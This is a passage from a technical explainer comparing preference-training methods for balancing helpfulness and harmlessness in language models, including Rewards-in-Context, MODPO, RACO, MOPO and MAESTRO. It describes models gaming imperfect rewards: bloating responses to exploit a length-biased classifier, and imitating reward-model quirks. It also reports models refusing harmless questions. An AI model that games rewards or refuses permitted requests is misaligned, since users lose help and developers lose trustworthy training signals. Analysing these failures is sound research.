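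Wang and colleagues suggest that negative learning may help DPO generalise to unfamiliar prompts. Movement towards the final answers is weak evidence of improvement, because those answers may be poor. A second test is more persuasive, since removing the negative part early in training lowered the model's win rate, as did removing the positive part later on. Each part seems useful even when it works against the direction the model is heading, perhaps because it stops the other from going too far.

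They used these findings to design controlled DPO, which changes the balance between the two parts during training:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cDPO}} = 2(1-\lambda_t)\,\mathcal{L}^{+} + 2\lambda_t\,\mathcal{L}^{-}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}^{+}$ is the positive part and $\mathcal{L}^{-}$ the negative part. The weight $\lambda_t$ rises during training, and a constant value of one half gives ordinary DPO. Controlled DPO had higher average win rates than DPO on all three models tested, with three runs each. But if $\lambda_t$ starts at zero, training begins without the negative part. Removing that part entirely was harmful in the earlier test, so the details of the schedule probably matter. The tests measured only overall preference, so it is unknown whether controlled DPO would stop a model from correcting one failure by falling into its opposite.

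## Can supervised fine-tuning work if the scores are written into the prompt?

A model can learn from preferences with the ordinary SFT loss instead of a preference loss. Developers can train it only on the best responses, or they can write each response's score into the prompt. The second approach has matched reinforcement learning in some experiments, but newer methods have outperformed it.

### Training on the best responses

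To select the best responses, developers sample several for each prompt, score them and run SFT on the highest-scoring one. In the bleach example, the reference model gives the careful answer, C, 10 per cent of the time. If C always scores highest, the best of two responses is C 19 per cent of the time, the best of five 41 per cent and the best of 16 81 per cent. SFT on the best of 16 would therefore make C more likely than DPO did, where its probability reached 0.69. This may be why SFT on the best of five responses came so close to DPO in the experiments by Pan and colleagues.

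Selection is a simple case of weighting. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) connects SFT with reinforcement learning through a framework called reward-weighted regression, in which better responses count for more in the loss. If the responses come from the reference model and response $y$ has weight $w(y)$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[w(y)\, \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

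and it is lowest when $\pi_\theta$ is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\, w$. Keeping only the responses above a certain score means giving them a weight of one and the rest a weight of zero. With $w(y) = e^{r(y)/\beta}$, the optimum is exactly the one that RLHF aims for. In theory, then, the SFT loss can produce the same model as reinforcement learning if it has the same rewards to work with.

This takes many samples when the best responses are rare. If C had a probability of 0.001, the best of 16 responses would be C 1.6 per cent of the time. Selection also discards most of the responses that developers have paid to generate and score.

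### How Rewards-in-Context works

Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Rewards-in-Context*, keep the poor responses in the training data and tell the model how poor they are. First, a separate reward model for each goal scores every response in the dataset. The researchers rescale the scores so that each goal has an average of zero and a standard deviation of one, round them to one decimal place and add them to the prompt. If the careful answer about bleach scored 1.3 for harmlessness and 0.9 for helpfulness, its prompt would become:

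> What happens if I mix bleach with the other cleaners under the sink? Harmless score: 1.3. Helpful score: 0.9.

The model then learns to write the careful answer in response to this longer prompt. The refusal might appear after the same question with scores of 1.1 and −1.6. The loss is the ordinary SFT loss with the scores $r_1, \dots, r_N$ as part of the input:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_j \log \pi_\theta(y_j \mid x, r_1, \dots, r_N, y_{<j})$$

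With the scores in the prompt, the model now converges to a separate mixture of responses for each combination of scores. In the bleach example, only C scores 0.8 on both goals, so an ideal model asked for those scores would always give C, even if C made up only a tenth of the data.

Good combinations of scores are scarce in real data, so the second stage generates more of them. The researchers take random training prompts and request the maximum score on every goal except one, for which they request a random score. The reward models score the new responses, and a filter keeps those that reach the 70th percentile on at least one goal. The researchers then continue SFT on these responses and on original examples that pass the same filter. A very helpful but unsafe response passes, which suits a model that must serve many different weightings of the goals. The scores in the prompt still mark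 that response as unsafe.

### Turning a user's weights into scores

If a user wants 70 per cent harmlessness and 30 per cent helpfulness, these weights must be converted into scores for the prompt. The obvious method is to map each weight onto the range of possible scores, which runs from about −4 to 4 after rescaling. Equal weights then become a score of zero on both goals, which is only the average of the training data.

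Yang and colleagues treat the choice of scores as an optimisation problem, in which the weighted total should be as high as possible within a limit on what the model can achieve. Under one version of the limit, the solution is to request the maximum on every goal whatever the weights are. They adjusted this so that users could still control the balance. With $N$ goals, any goal with a weight of at least $1/N$ gets the maximum request, and for the others the requested score is

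$$R_i = N w_i\,(r_i^{\max} - r_i^{\min}) + r_i^{\min}$$

| Weights (harmlessness, helpfulness) | Scores under the obvious rule | Scores under the adjusted rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 | 4, 4 |
| 0.7, 0.3 | 1.6, −1.6 | 4, 0.8 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 3.2, −3.2 | 4, −2.4 |
| 1, 0 | 4, −4 | 4, −4 |

The adjusted rule gave better results in the experiments, and so did another solution to the same problem. As the last row of the table shows, both rules turn a weight of zero for helpfulness into a request for the least helpful response possible, although a weight of zero normally means that a goal doesn't matter.

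### The original results

Yang and colleagues used Llama-2-7B to compare their method with reinforcement learning, which trains a separate model for each weighting, and with weight averaging, which merges the parameters of single-goal models. Their method reached a better front than either on two pairs of goals for a chatbot and two for summaries of Reddit posts. The first stage alone produced a reasonable front, and the second improved it.

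Rewards-in-Context also used much less compute. It took 54 GPU hours without the second stage and 153 with two rounds of it, compared with 623 for weight averaging and 1,477 for reinforcement learning with five weightings. The 153 hours are about 10 per cent of the reinforcement learning total, but that percentage depends on the number of weightings, since each one adds another reinforcement learning run. A developer who needed only one weighting would save about half the GPU hours.

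The new method's advantage on summaries may come partly from its starting point, as Yang and colleagues suggest. The base model's summaries were already faithful to the original posts, and ordinary SFT made them less so. Reinforcement learning and weight averaging both started from the SFT model and had trouble recovering the lost faithfulness, whereas the new method started from the base model. The comparison on summaries may therefore reflect the different starting models as well as the effect of putting scores in the prompt.

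### How the method has fared since

Two studies from 2026 use Rewards-in-Context as a baseline for new methods that also train a single model but use reinforcement learning and put the user's weights in the prompt. In *One Model for All*, He, Yang and colleagues tested it on the same chatbot data as the original paper. Lee and colleagues tested it on BeaverTails, a dataset with more harmful prompts, and on Reddit summaries. The table gives the hypervolume for each method, and the numbers are comparable only within a row.

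| Study and goals | Weight averaging | Scores in the prompt, SFT | Weights in the prompt, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues: humour and helpfulness | 6.1 | 6.7 | 14.2 |
| He and colleagues: harmlessness and helpfulness | 8.9 | 9.3 | 10.2 |
| Lee and colleagues: humour and helpfulness | 5.5 | 4.5 | 8.9 |
| Lee and colleagues: harmlessness and helpfulness | 8.8 | 6.6 | 10.6 |
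| Lee and colleagues: summary quality and faithfulness | 0.9 | 1.3 | 1.5 |

On the original data, SFT with scores still beats weight averaging by a small margin. It also roughly equals reinforcement learning with a separate model for each weighting, which had an average hypervolume of 7.9 against 8.0 for SFT. On BeaverTails it falls behind weight averaging. Its clearest win over weight averaging in Lee and colleagues' study was on summaries, where the two goals hardly conflict. They found that the reward models for summaries ranked pairs of responses almost independently, while those for harmlessness and helpfulness ranked about three pairs in four in opposite orders.

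The saving in computing time has shrunk too. Lee and colleagues measured 20 GPU hours for SFT with scores, 19 for weight averaging, 102 for reinforcement learning at eleven weightings, and 9 for their own method.

SFT with scores also gave looser control over the balance. He and colleagues measured control by rank correlation, where 1 means perfect order. SFT with scores averaged 0.85, compared with 0.98 for weight averaging and 1.00 for the new method. For humour and helpfulness, SFT with scores reached only 0.78, which means about one pair of weightings in nine came out in the wrong order.

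He and colleagues attribute the weaker results to the lack of explicit policy improvement, meaning that the loss does not directly push the model towards higher rewards. The second stage does so only indirectly, by changing which responses the model imitates. The researchers in both studies were testing their own methods, so they had more reason to tune those than the baseline.

### Asking for a score is not the same as controlling the result

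The adjusted rule often sets target scores that are rare in the model's training data. If scores followed a normal distribution, only about five of the 160,000 responses in the chatbot data would reach 4 on a given goal, and if the goals were also independent, almost certainly none would reach 4 on both. Prompting for 4 on both therefore requires the model to extrapolate beyond its data. Adding new responses near the front to the training data narrows this gap, but the model has to generate those responses first.

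Extreme requests also make the method depend heavily on its reward models. Some responses score very highly because they are very good, and others because the reward model overrates them. The fine-tuned model learns to imitate both. Lee and colleagues rescored every method's responses with reward models that were not used in training. SFT with scores fell far behind the methods based on reinforcement learning, while their own method kept its lead. They conclude that the SFT model had learned to reproduce the behaviour of particular reward models rather than the goals behind them.

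Part of that test needs careful interpretation because one of the original reward models was faulty. On one dataset, it rewarded models for refusing harmless questions, such as one about the health benefits of yoghurt, which distorted every method's results. The BeaverTails results don't have this problem, since refusing is usually correct on that dataset, and they show the same collapse.

Another problem is that the model learns which responses tend to accompany a score, not what causes the score. If most of the harmless responses in the data are refusals, asking for a higher harmlessness score will produce more refusals, even though the user never asked for less help. Including scores for the other goals in the prompt can counter this, but only if the data contain responses that are both harmless and helpful.

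*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that methods of this kind may offer limited control and be sensitive to how the prompt expresses the weights. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can also be misused. A model that has learned to write harmful responses on request will do so for anyone who can set the harmlessness score, so developers need to prevent users from setting it or add other safeguards.

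### Adding DPO to the same idea

*Controllable Preference Optimization* (Guo, Cui and colleagues, 2024) trains a model on prompts that contain scores, such as "Helpfulness: 5" on a scale from 1 to 5. It uses SFT first and then DPO, so readers can see what DPO adds when the model already receives the scores.

In the DPO stage, the preferred response depends on the scores requested in the prompt. A response loses points in proportion to its distance from each requested score, and gains points for scoring high on goals with no requested score. Suppose that two responses are equally honest, but one scores 3 for helpfulness and the other 5. The first is preferred if the prompt requests a helpfulness score of 3, and the second if it doesn't request a helpfulness score. The same two responses can therefore form opposite preference pairs, so the model has to use the request to determine which to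 favour.

The researchers trained Mistral-7B on about 114,000 examples for SFT and 120,000 pairs for DPO. Each goal had its own test, which GPT-4 scored from 1 to 10. The harmlessness test used 200 prompts designed to trick the model into misbehaving.

| Training | Helpfulness | Honesty | Harmlessness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 6.53 | 8.20 | 2.58 | 5.77 |
| DPO | 5.99 | 8.02 | 5.14 | 6.38 |
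| SFT with scores | 6.43 | 8.50 | 5.18 | 6.70 |
| SFT then DPO, both with scores | 7.11 | 8.66 | 7.30 | 7.69 |

Writing the scores into the prompt raised the SFT average by 0.93, enough to overtake ordinary DPO. The DPO stage then added another 0.99. More than two thirds of that gain came from harmlessness, and honesty hardly changed.

However, the models with scores had an advantage over the others, because on each test the prompt requested a 5 for the goal that the test measured. The average of 7.69 therefore combines results from three different requests. The next table shows how the same model did when it received one of those requests on every test.

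| Request in every prompt | Helpfulness | Honesty | Harmlessness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness: 5 | 7.11 | 8.30 | 3.37 | 6.26 |
| Honesty: 5 | 6.22 | 8.66 | 5.27 | 6.71 |
| Harmlessness: 5 | 4.09 | 6.37 | 7.30 | 5.92 |

No single request scores above 6.71. Asking for harmlessness lowers helpfulness by three points, as one would expect if the model associates harmlessness with refusing. A chatbot would need a way to recognise dangerous prompts before it could choose the right request, and recognising them is a large part of the balancing problem.

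Combining requests may work better. In one example, a user asks how to hide money from the police. With requests for helpfulness and honesty, the model lists methods such as offshore accounts and shell companies. With a request for harmlessness added, the output includes an explanation that this is illegal and suggestions for lawful ways to protect savings. Developers want this kind of compromise, though one example can't show how often it happens.

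### Inferring a reward from demonstrations

The scores so far have come from reward models or GPT-4. Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, ask whether a reward can be inferred from demonstrations alone. Inverse reinforcement learning takes examples of good behaviour and works out the reward that the behaviour seems to maximise.

Their method describes each response by eight features, including its length, its topics, and scores for helpfulness and harmlessness from another language model. A simple classifier $D$ then learns to tell demonstrations from the model's own responses using only these features, which the paper writes as $\phi(x,y)$. The reward is

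$$r(x,y) = \log D(\phi(x,y))$$

The reward is higher when the classifier rates a response as more like a demonstration. Reinforcement learning trains the model to increase this reward, and the researchers keep refitting the classifier as the model changes.

The paper tests this on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with 4,000 demonstrations that GPT-5.1 wrote for adults or children, so the model was not imitating humans, despite the paper's title. The table shows win rates against the original model, with Gemini as judge.

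| Further training | Starting from the original model | Starting after SFT |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 79.0% |
| DPO | 46.9% | 82.0% |
| Reinforcement learning on helpfulness and harmlessness scores | 72.4% | 73.8% |
| Reinforcement learning on the inferred reward | 72.1% | 85.8% |

Training with the inferred reward after SFT added 6.8 points, although the model had already trained on the same demonstrations. This is probably because the model trains only on the demonstrator's text during SFT, but receives feedback on its own outputs in the second stage. DPO, with the demonstrations as chosen responses and the model's earlier outputs as rejected ones, gained three points, which is small enough to be chance.

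The third row, where the reward is the plain average of helpfulness and harmlessness, is the most relevant to balancing goals. Using this reward after SFT made the model worse. The inferred reward uses the same two scores, but the classifier learns from the demonstrations how much of each is typical and how they combine with length and topic. Demonstrations can therefore contain information about a good balance that SFT does not fully extract. The scores still come from another language model, so the demonstrations are not quite the only source of information.

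The benefit varied in other tests. With a Gemma model, the win rate rose from 50.1 per cent after SFT to 61.8 per cent with the inferred reward, but rewarding the two scores directly raised it to 75.9 per cent. On UltraFeedback prompts, the inferred reward did better without an SFT stage (71.7 per cent) than with one (66.6 per cent).

The reward was also easy to exploit when the researchers stopped refitting it. The classifier had learned that demonstrations tend to be long, so the model's average response grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, and its win rate was only 58.1 per cent. With refitting, responses stayed near 648 tokens. Removing length from the features worked about as well, with a win rate of 84.6 per cent whether or not training had begun with SFT.

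### How much is due to the loss?

In Guo and colleagues' experiment, about half of the improvement over ordinary SFT appears after adding scores, and the other half after adding DPO. Neither half isolates the effect of the added method. The first also includes the benefit of telling the model what each test measures, and the second includes the effect of training on another 120,000 pairs, which contain information of their own.

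Other evidence suggests that the form of the loss matters less than that even split implies. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that DPO and two other losses performed similarly on fixed preference data when well tuned, though two further losses did worse. When a model trains on its own fresh responses, the quality of the reward model is critical. The theory behind the weighted SFT loss supports the same point.

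Much of the gap between ordinary SFT and preference training seems to come from information that SFT does not normally receive. Putting scores in the prompt is an easy way to supply some of it. In the 2026 comparisons, SFT with scores in the prompt still trailed methods that repeatedly score the model's own responses during training. Those methods change both the loss and the information, so no study has yet reliably measured what percentage of the gap comes from each.

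## How do preference methods weigh several goals at once?

A model trained with ordinary DPO learns whatever balance between goals the preference labels reflect. DPO has no separate setting for this balance, so a developer who wants a different one has to change the labels, the loss or the prompts. Methods for doing this differ mainly in who chooses the balance and when.

### One label for overall quality

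The simplest approach is to ask labellers which response is better overall and run DPO on their answers. The labellers then decide how much each goal counts, but the data don't record this weighting.

In the bleach example, the careful answer scores 0.8 on both goals, the bare answer scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, and the refusal scores 0 for helpfulness and 1 for safety. A labeller who adds up weighted scores prefers the careful answer to the bare one if helpfulness has a weight below 0.8, and prefers it to the refusal if the weight is above 0.2. Two labellers with helpfulness weights of 0.3 and 0.7 would therefore label both pairs identically and disagree only when comparing the bare answer with the refusal. If the data lack such comparisons, nobody can tell which weights the labellers used.

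Collecting a separate label for each goal leaves open how to balance the goals, but the obvious ways of training on those labels lose many of the possible trade-offs. Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2025) illustrated this in *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* with an artificial problem whose true Pareto front they could calculate. They ran DPO separately on labels for one goal, on labels for the other, on only the pairs where the two labels agreed, and on labels generated from a weighted sum of the two rewards. Each policy missed large parts of the front.

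Keeping only the pairs on which the goals agree looks like a way to avoid choosing a balance, but it implies a particular one. Suppose that the first response in a pair leads by $d_1$ on one goal and $d_2$ on the other, and that each label follows the Bradley–Terry model independently. Among pairs where the labels agree, the odds that both favour the first response are

$$\frac{\sigma(d_1)\,\sigma(d_2)}{\sigma(-d_1)\,\sigma(-d_2)} = e^{d_1 + d_2}$$

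The Bradley–Terry model gives the same odds for the sum of the two rewards. So in theory, DPO on the agreeing pairs has the same optimum as weighting the goals equally and halving $\beta$.

### A weight inside the loss

Multi-objective direct preference optimisation (MODPO) lets the developer set the weight. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, derived it from the same formula as DPO. The method takes preference pairs from one goal and a reward model for the other. If the first goal has weight $w$ and the second $1-w$, the ideal model satisfies

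$$\beta\,[\,s(x,y_w) - s(x,y_l)\,] = w\,\Delta r_1 + (1-w)\,\Delta r_2$$

where $s$ is the shift in a response's log probability and $\Delta r_1$ and $\Delta r_2$ are the chosen response's leads on the two goals. The labels depend only on $\Delta r_1$. Solving for it and putting the result into the Bradley–Terry formula gives the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MODPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{w}\Big(\beta\,[\,s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\,] - (1-w)\,m\Big)\right)\right]$$

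The margin $m$ is the reward model's estimate of $\Delta r_2$. When $w = 1$, the margin disappears and the loss is ordinary DPO.

Suppose that helpfulness supplies the labels, and labellers compare the bare answer with the careful one many times. The bare answer leads by 0.2 on helpfulness, so they choose it 55 per cent of the time. On safety it trails by 0.8, so $m = -0.8$. Let $g$ be the bare answer's shift minus the careful answer's. Training settles where the expression inside $\sigma$ equals 0.2, because that value reproduces the 55 per cent. With $\beta = 0.1$, the two weights give

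$$w = 0.5:\quad \frac{0.1g + 0.40}{0.5} = 0.2 \;\Rightarrow\; g = -3 \qquad\qquad w = 0.9:\quad \frac{0.1g + 0.08}{0.9} = 0.2 \;\Rightarrow\; g = 1$$

At equal weights, the bare answer becomes about 20 times less likely relative to the careful one, even though most labels favour the bare answer. At a weight of 0.9, it becomes 2.7 times more likely. The same labels can therefore push the model in opposite directions, depending on the weights. When training starts at $g = 0$, the equal-weights loss predicts that 69 per cent of labellers will choose the bare answer. Only 55 per cent do, so training lowers that answer's probability.

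Each weight still needs its own trained model, but these models can all use the same reward model. The second goal doesn't need its own preference pairs. For long answers to factual questions, Zhou and colleagues combined human preferences with reward models for relevance, factuality or completeness. They trained these reward models on records of specific errors.

The MODPO experiments also balanced helpfulness against harmlessness, using 10,000 examples from BeaverTails. MODPO's Pareto fronts were at least as good as those from reinforcement learning on a weighted reward, with about a third of the compute. At the time, this was good evidence that balancing goals did not require reinforcement learning.

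DPO loss weighting, one of the simpler baselines in that study, mixes pairs from both goals and multiplies each goal's DPO loss by its weight. In the bleach example, it gives $g = -2.8$ at equal weights, almost the same as MODPO. The two methods give noticeably different results when each goal's labels are nearly unanimous, for the reason given earlier about pooled labels.

### When the two losses pull apart

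Loss weighting can also be difficult because the gradients of different losses can conflict during training. Two gradients conflict when their dot product is negative, so a small step against one gradient reduces its loss but increases the other.

A model with two parameters might have a loss gradient of (1, 0) for summary quality and (−1.2, 1.6) for conciseness. Weighting these by 0.8 and 0.2 gives a combined gradient of (0.56, 0.32). A small step against the combined gradient lowers the quality loss at a rate of 0.56 but raises the conciseness loss at a rate of 0.16, although other directions would lower both.

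*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, published at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, proposes a method called RACO that corrects such steps. It builds on conflict-averse gradient descent (CAGrad), which adds a correction to the weighted gradient to maximise the improvement of the goal that improves least. A setting $c$ limits the correction's length. The correction mixes the two gradients and can favour the goal the user cares less about. RACO therefore caps each gradient's share of the mixture at that goal's objective weight, then restores the correction to its original length. The table shows the rates of improvement in the example with $c = 0.7$.

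| Step | Quality (weight 0.8) | Conciseness (weight 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient | 0.56 | −0.16 |
| With CAGrad's correction | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| With RACO's clipped correction | 0.87 | −0.01 |

CAGrad improves both goals equally, even though the user gave quality a weight of 0.8 and conciseness 0.2. Clipping restores the emphasis on quality and almost eliminates the harm to conciseness. The figure for quality is high partly because the step is longer. If the step were the same length as the weighted gradient, the figure would be 0.52.

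RACO provably converges to a point where no small change improves every goal, and this point is also stationary for the weighted loss. Training with loss weighting also moves towards stationary points of that loss, so RACO mainly changes the path training takes. It may still produce a different model, because a neural network's loss has many stationary points and training usually stops before reaching one.

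The first experiment used 92,858 pairs of Reddit summaries. Human labels determined which summary was preferred for quality, and the shorter one was preferred for conciseness. The conflict rate was 60 per cent. When one goal was weighted at 0.8 and the other at 0.2, loss weighting and a rival method called AMoPO generally improved the favoured goal but worsened the other. RACO improved both goals on Qwen3-4B. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with quality weighted at 0.8, only RACO improved both.

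The experiment measured how strongly the model favoured the preferred summary on each goal, from 0 to 1. When the goals conflict on a pair, its two scores always add up to one, so a gain on both averages must involve the pairs where the goals agree. RACO seems to have learned those pairs better, which is useful but doesn't mean it found summaries that resolve the conflict.

A second experiment, on quality and faithfulness, is better evidence because the summaries that were scored were written by the models themselves. RACO again had the best Pareto front on both models. Its lead was largest, and clipping made the most difference, when the weights were far from equal.

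To test safety, the researchers trained four Qwen and Gemma models on BeaverTails and used GPT-5.1 to compare the responses, with priority given to harmlessness. With a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness, RACO won between 53 and 77 per cent of comparisons with the two rival methods. With a weight of 0.2 on helpfulness and 0.8 on harmlessness, its win rate fell as low as 43 per cent against one of them. The researchers explain that RACO gave up a little harmlessness for a lot of helpfulness, and that this way of scoring undervalues that trade-off. But a user who puts a weight of 0.8 on harmlessness might well prefer the more harmless responses too.

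Tan and colleagues take almost the opposite view in *Beyond Compromise*. They argue that avoiding every loss can trap a model in a mediocre compromise, and that training should sometimes let one goal get worse for a while. Their method, Pareto-Lenient Consensus, uses reinforcement learning and calculates an advantage for each goal, which measures how much better or worse than expected a token turned out to be. When one goal's advantage is negative and the others have a combined advantage $S$ above zero, the method multiplies the negative one by

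$$m = 2\,\sigma(-S/\tau)$$

This factor is 1 when $S$ is zero and approaches 0 as $S$ grows. The setting $\tau$ controls how quickly that happens.

Suppose a token has an advantage of 1 for helpfulness and −1.5 for safety. With equal weights the total is −0.25, so ordinary training would make the token less likely. With $\tau = 0.5$, the factor is 0.24 and the total becomes 0.32, so the method makes the token more likely. It would make the token less likely only if the loss in safety were more than four times the gain in helpfulness. When two goals conflict there is no majority, and a gain on either one can outweigh a larger loss on the other. Tan and colleagues prove that this effect fades, but the proof assumes that the advantages shrink towards zero as training ends.

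DeepSeek-V3.2 scored the method 5.71 out of 10 for helpfulness and 9.28 for harmlessness when the two goals were weighted equally on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The closest rival by average score was a model trained for a single goal, which scored 5.79 and 8.47. (That goal was probably helpfulness, although the paper appears to have swapped the labels of its two single-goal models.) The method's advantage was in harmlessness, which is reassuring given how it treats losses.

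The results varied greatly and irregularly with $\tau$. In a test with humour and helpfulness, the two rewards added up to 2.68 at $\tau = 0.01$, 1.66 at 0.5 and 2.38 at 1. A developer would have to tune $\tau$ for each pair of goals.

### A minimum instead of a weight

Agnihotri and colleagues ask what a request for "0.6 helpful, 0.4 safe" would even mean. Their method, multi-objective preference optimisation (MOPO), replaces the weight with a minimum. It maximises one goal while keeping the others above set levels. Let $p_1(y)$ and $p_2(y)$ be the probabilities that labellers prefer response $y$ to a typical response in the data on each goal. With two goals, the problem is

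$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\,p_1(y)\,] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\,p_2(y)\,] \ge b$$

and its solution has the form

$$\pi^*(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{\left(p_1(y) + \lambda p_2(y)\right)/\beta}$$

The weight $\lambda$ on a goal rises while the model scores below the minimum set for that goal and falls while it scores above it. The solution therefore still optimises a weighted sum of the goals, but the algorithm finds the weight. Setting a minimum doesn't produce models that a weighted sum couldn't, but it saves the developer from guessing which weight will meet a requirement.

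The table applies the idea to the bleach example, using the original scores in place of preference probabilities. It maximises helpfulness with $\beta = 0.1$ and sets a minimum for average safety.

| Minimum average safety | λ | Bare answer | Refusal | Careful answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.97 | under 0.001 | 0.03 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.003 | 0.62 |
| 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.93 |

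The model meets the minimum average score of 0.50 while giving the bare answer 38 per cent of the time, because the careful answers raise the average. A developer who wants to limit unsafe responses should score each response as safe or unsafe, so that the minimum applies to the share of safe responses.

A minimum suits an external requirement, such as a rule that at most one response in a hundred may break a content policy. If somebody changes the scale of the safety scores, a minimum converted to the new scale keeps its meaning, but a weight of 0.4 does not. A weight is more practical when neither goal has a natural threshold or when nobody knows what the model can achieve. A minimum that is too low has no effect, and no model can meet one that is too high.

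Preferences estimated from limited data contain errors, so a model can meet the minimum on the training pairs but fall below it in use. MOPO therefore applies the minimum to a deliberately pessimistic estimate, which gives more weight to examples on which the model does badly, within a set distance of the reference model.

Agnihotri and colleagues report that their language models dominated models trained with the baseline methods. In *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, Agnihotri (2025) connects the method to earlier work on constrained reinforcement learning, such as training a robot to complete a task while avoiding physical hazards.

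### Choosing the weight after training

With MODPO, RACO or Pareto-Lenient Consensus, a developer needs a separate model for each weighting. *Rewarded soups* (2023) avoids this by training one specialist per goal and averaging the specialists' parameters. If $\theta_i$ stands for the parameters of the specialist for goal $i$, the combined model has parameters

$$\theta(w) = \sum_i w_i\,\theta_i$$

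Changing the weighting requires no further training. The specialists must share an architecture and a starting point, and averaging works well only if the models produced by interpolating between them also perform well. When training has changed the parameters only slightly, log probabilities are roughly linear in them, so the average should behave like the geometric mixture described earlier. Larger changes can make this approximation inaccurate. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, the average of the two specialists scored 4.03 for helpfulness and 8.33 for harmlessness, and one of the specialists did better on both goals.

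The other option is a single model that takes the weights from its prompt, as in Lee and colleagues' MAESTRO. Each prompt begins with an instruction such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", and reinforcement learning trains the model on a reward weighted the same way. The algorithm also chooses which weightings to train on. All weightings start out equally likely, and those that produce poor rewards on a small batch are then used more often. The algorithm compares responses by something close to their rank within the batch, so that the goal with the largest reward values doesn't dominate this choice.

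Responses to a question about which animals to hunt for fun show the effect. With all the weight on helpfulness, the model lists animals. With equal weights, it lists them and advises the user to check local laws and get a licence. With all the weight on harmlessness, it refuses. The equal-weights response resembles the careful answer about bleach, while the refusal is unnecessary because hunting is often legal.

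The next table compares the resources that several methods need to cover all weightings of harmlessness and helpfulness, and gives each method's weighted reward at its worst weighting, averaged over five runs. Bone Soups is a variant of parameter averaging whose specialist models train on uneven mixtures of the goals. Panacea builds the goal weights into the model's internal layers. Rewards-in-Context is the SFT method that puts scores in the prompt.

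| Method | GPU hours | Worst case: harmlessness and helpfulness | Worst case: humour and helpfulness | Worst case: summary quality and faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soups | 18.5 | 0.29 | 0.35 | −0.27 |
| Bone Soups | at least 18.8 | 0.41 | 0.67 | −0.18 |
| Panacea | 20.4 | 0.32 | 0.20 | −0.62 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 20.1 | 0.02 | −0.05 | −0.24 |
| MAESTRO | 9.0 | 0.76 | 1.08 | −0.28 |

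MAESTRO clearly leads on the first two pairs of goals. This worst-case measure favours it because its training concentrates on the weightings where it performs worst, but it also had the largest hypervolume on both pairs. On summaries, where the two goals hardly conflict, its worst case was no better than that of rewarded soups.

MAESTRO covers every weighting in about nine GPU hours. Reinforcement learning with a separate model for each weighting takes about nine GPU hours per model, so MAESTRO saves compute only when a developer needs more than one weighting.

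The model's ability to follow weights also carried over to goals it wasn't trained on. Lee and colleagues asked a model trained on one pair of goals to balance the other pair, changing only the instruction. Its responses covered a range four to five times as wide as the base model's with the same instructions.

DPO may be less suited to this kind of training. MO-ODPO, an earlier method that also puts the weights in the prompt, samples two responses, labels the one with the higher weighted reward as chosen, and applies the DPO loss. When Lee and colleagues tried to reproduce it on Llama-2-7B, the models barely responded to the weights. They point out that the weights affect training only if they change which response wins. If one response is better on both goals, every weighting gives the same label. The original study reported a wide range of trade-offs with a larger model and more training,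 so the problem may be specific to small models.

### Can richer prompts move the front?

All these methods choose a point on a front or try to get closer to it. Huang and colleagues argue that the training prompts limit how good the front can be. A prompt that asks only for something harmful leaves little room for a helpful answer, and an everyday prompt gives the model no practice in being safe. On safety prompts, more than 30 per cent of their model's responses received the lowest of five helpfulness scores.

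The MORA method finds prompts that the model being trained usually answers unhelpfully, and has a language model merge each one with a different kind of request. The model being trained then answers several versions of each merged prompt many times. MORA keeps the versions that produce both acceptable and unacceptable responses, and selects the one with the widest gap between its best acceptable response and its worst unacceptable one. Those two responses become the preference pair. The researchers replaced their safety data with 5,856 examples made this way.

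The table shows results for a Llama 3 model trained for both goals at once. Harmlessness is the share of safe responses to AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, and helpfulness is a win rate on the everyday instructions in AlpacaEval.

| Training | Harmless | Helpful |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 46.7% | 50.0% |
| DPO on mixed pairs | 56.2% | 71.1% |
| Averaging the parameters of DPO models | 60.4% | 67.3% |
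| Multi-objective decoding | 67.3% | 68.3% |
| MODPO | 69.4% | 75.0% |
| MO-ODPO | 95.0% | 69.1% |
| MORA | 96.5% | 79.1% |

MORA scores best on both goals, but this doesn't establish that the prompts were the obstacle. Huang and colleagues' main argument is that drawing more responses to the original prompts didn't help, because the distribution of helpfulness scores hardly changed across 16, 32 and 64 responses per prompt. If that distribution covers every response, it should stay the same however many they drew. A ceiling would show up in the best response to each prompt, whose score would stop rising as they drew more.

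Their DPO runs on both goals at once are a better test because they used the best safe response to each prompt. Raising the number of samples from 16 to 32 or 64 changed harmlessness and the win rate by less than two percentage points. This small effect could be due to the model as easily as the prompts. The researchers could have checked which by keeping the prompts and taking responses from a stronger model.

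The comparison with other methods also changes several things at once. MORA trains on the model's own responses to new prompts, with pairs selected for a wide gap, while the other methods used existing responses to the original prompts. In another experiment, the researchers kept 10,000 ordinary safety examples and added up to 5,000 from MORA. The win rate rose steadily to about 73 per cent, and harmlessness stayed above 97 per cent. This suggests that the new examples help, although the total amount of data also grew.

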